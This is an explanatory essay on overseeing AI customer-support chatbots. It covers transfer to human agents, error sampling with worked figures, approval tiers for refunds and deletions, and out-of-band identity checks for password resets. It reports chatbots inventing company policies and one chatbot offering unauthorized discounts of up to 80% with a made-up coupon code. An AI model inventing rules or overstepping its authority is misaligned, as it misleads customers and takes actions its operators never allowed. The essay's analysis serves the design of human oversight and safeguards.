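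Handing a chat over to a worker worked well when the AI had reached the limit of its ability, and badly when the customer was already angry. The program usually detected anger late in the chat. By then the workers also made less effort, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They may have thought they could no longer satisfy the customer. They may also have had little to gain from trying harder, because Alibaba paid them per chat for these, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the other chats.

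A late transfer probably does less harm than the table suggests. The researchers matched chats by features such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but they couldn't account for which customers would have become angry with a human agent too. Some of these chats would have gone badly whoever handled them. Still, the pattern supports an early transfer. A customer should be able to ask for a person at any time, and the system should offer one after its first failed answer, without waiting for signs of anger. It should also pass on the whole conversation so the agent can see any wrong promise in it.

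Easy transfers only work if there are enough agents to take them. If 35% of 10,000 daily chats end without an agent's help, agents still have to take over the other 6,500. A company that cut its staff to match the chatbot's advertised success rate will have a queue.

### How much support runs without people

Companies' own figures suggest that automated support has become common. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that the payments company Klarna brought people back into customer service after claiming that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees. Klarna's chief executive denied that this was a retreat from AI. Sacra's investor research, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, supports his account, reporting that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The company seems to have kept automating easy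 questions while offering human help as a premium service.

Cursor also kept using automated support. Eight months after the invented policy, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported the company's statement that an internal AI system handled 80% of its employees' support tickets. Figures like these count the tickets a system handled, whether or not its answers were right, so they would have included Sam's reply.

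The effect on jobs is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported economists' explanations for why offshore call centres have been resilient, including that AI makes it easier to hire across language barriers. A sociologist it interviewed thought AI might not yet be good enough to replace the agents. If so, those jobs will become less secure as the models improve.

### What sampling can find

When software answers customers directly, the company often checks a sample of conversations afterwards. Human agents get little more oversight than this. At the company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers held weekly coaching sessions but could review only a small fraction of each agent's chats.

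Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 chats a day and makes a serious error in one out of every thousand. Reviewers read a random 2%:

errors per day: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

errors in the sample: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

The reviewers read 200 chats a day, which takes ten hours at three minutes a chat. They come across an error about once every five days, and on 82% of days (0.98¹⁰) they see none. If they recognise 60% of the errors they read, they catch 0.12 a day, or one for every 83 that reach customers. Reading enough chats to see half the errors would take 250 hours a day.

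A day without errors in the sample is also weak evidence that the system is working well. By the 3/n rule, 200 clean chats show only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%, so there could still be almost 150 errors a day. The company needs several weeks of samples to estimate a rate of one in a thousand with any confidence.

Sampling is much better at catching mistakes that the system repeats. If a chatbot gives 200 customers a day the same invented login rule, the sample will contain four of those chats on average, and the chance of missing them all is about 2%. The reviewer still has to compare the rule with the company's policies, because an invented rule can sound reasonable.

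A company can also choose the chats more carefully. Suppose a simple program picks out the 500 chats a day that mention money, deadlines or account access, and that these contain six of the ten errors. If reviewers read 150 of those and 50 chosen at random from all 10,000, they will see about 1.8 errors a day, nine times as many as in 200 chats chosen at random. The random 50 are still necessary because they can reveal kinds of error that the program isn't designed to find.

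With any of these methods, the customer reads the answer before a reviewer does. The company can still search its records for other conversations with the same mistake and write to those customers before they act on it. If Air Canada had found its chatbot's error this way, it could have warned passengers before they bought tickets, or honoured the chatbot's promise without a legal dispute.

### Refunds, discounts and other actions

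A correction comes too late if the system has already done something that nobody can undo. A company should therefore decide in advance which actions need approval before effect, according to how hard they are to reverse:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Send another copy of an invoice to the address on file | There is nothing to undo | Occasional sampling |
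| Refund 15 euros to the card the customer paid with | Rarely worth trying, but the loss is small | A daily limit and sampling |
| Refund 900 euros to a new bank account | Often not | An agent's approval after checking the payment record |
| Delete a customer's account | Perhaps not | Approval, and a few days' delay before deletion |
| Reset a password | The password, but not what an intruder has read or copied | Proof of identity from outside the conversation |

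A system can make an expensive promise even if it has no power to fulfil it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a support chatbot that, without authority, offered a customer larger and larger discounts, up to 80%, and then produced a coupon code. The shop's ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

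The ordering system was a safeguard here because it accepted only codes the shop had issued. A similar program could stop the chatbot from offering discounts that aren't on a list.

A person can approve an action quickly. *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that an adviser at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a request to an AI tool. The adviser still decides whether to give the discount. Much of the time companies hope to save by letting software act alone may be time their staff spend on awkward software, and companies can save that time while staff still make the decisions.

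### Why a password reset needs outside proof

A company's help desk receives the message "I'm locked out and I have a presentation in ten minutes," and the AI system recommends a password reset. This is the right fix if the message comes from the employee, but it gives an intruder access to the company's files if the sender is pretending to be the employee. The reset can solve the stated problem in both cases, so a help desk agent who checks only for that will approve it.

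In July 2025, Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk. According to the lawsuit, a criminal phoned the help desk in August 2023, pretended to be a locked-out employee and obtained new login details without having to prove their identity. Clorox blamed this for a cyberattack that it said caused about $380 million in damage. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for limited help-desk services, not for cybersecurity. The help-desk agents were people, but an AI system that followed the same procedure would have the same weakness, and could repeat the mistake at any hour for any number of callers.

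Reading the conversation more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the impostor controls everything in it. The impostor may have names, staff numbers and dates of birth from an earlier theft, and software can imitate a voice. A second AI model that reads the same chat has the same evidence as the first, which makes a common-cause error more likely.

Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 reset requests a month, one of them from an impostor. If the help desk checks identity with personal questions, and these stop only 20% of impostors because most have researched the answers, an impostor gets through about ten times a year. If it instead requires confirmation on a device the employee registered earlier, and this stops 99% of impostors, one gets through about every eight years.

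Proof of identity has to come through a channel that existed before the request. An agent can call the number in the personnel file, but not one the caller has just supplied. The reset software should also block the reset until the identity system has recorded a successful check, whatever the AI recommends and however urgent the request sounds. Otherwise a tired agent, or a model trained to be helpful, can make an exception.

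Employees who have lost their registered phone are hard to verify, and impostors will claim to be among them. Someone who knows the employee can confirm their identity in person or on a video call started by the help desk. This may take an hour, and the employee may miss the presentation, but that is usually much less harmful than letting an intruder into the network.

### Seconds for a chat, hours for a ticket

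The time available for these checks depends on how the customer got in touch. On Taobao, customers in the 2024 experiment waited about 15 seconds on average for each reply, from workers who were often handling three chats at once. That is enough time for a document search and a few fixed rules, but not for a model that reasons for minutes. People may tolerate a slower chatbot than designers once assumed, but a worker with several open chats still has little time to read each draft.

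A chat can also move to a slower channel. When a customer asks about a refund, for example, the system can answer the simple part of the question at once, say that a person will confirm the refund by email, and pass the case to an agent. The customer then knows what to expect, and the agent doesn't have to approve a payment while the customer waits.

Support teams usually have hours to answer an email or ticket. If a company promises a reply within four hours, a model that takes four minutes uses less than 2% of the limit, leaving time for slow reasoning, a second model and a person's review. Cursor's invented policy went out by email, so its customers could have waited while someone checked whether the policy existed.

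A later deadline lets agents spread the morning's emails over the afternoon and ask a specialist about the difficult ones, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work. If agents review 1,000 emails a day and spend two minutes on each, they need about 33 hours of staff time, whether customers expect an answer in ten minutes or by tomorrow.

Agents can also read similar emails together. When forty customers complain in one morning about being logged out, the cause is probably a real fault, though a single complaint may be a misunderstanding. If the company holds the AI's replies for half an hour before sending them, an agent who notices the pattern can stop the replies still in the queue and tell the engineers.
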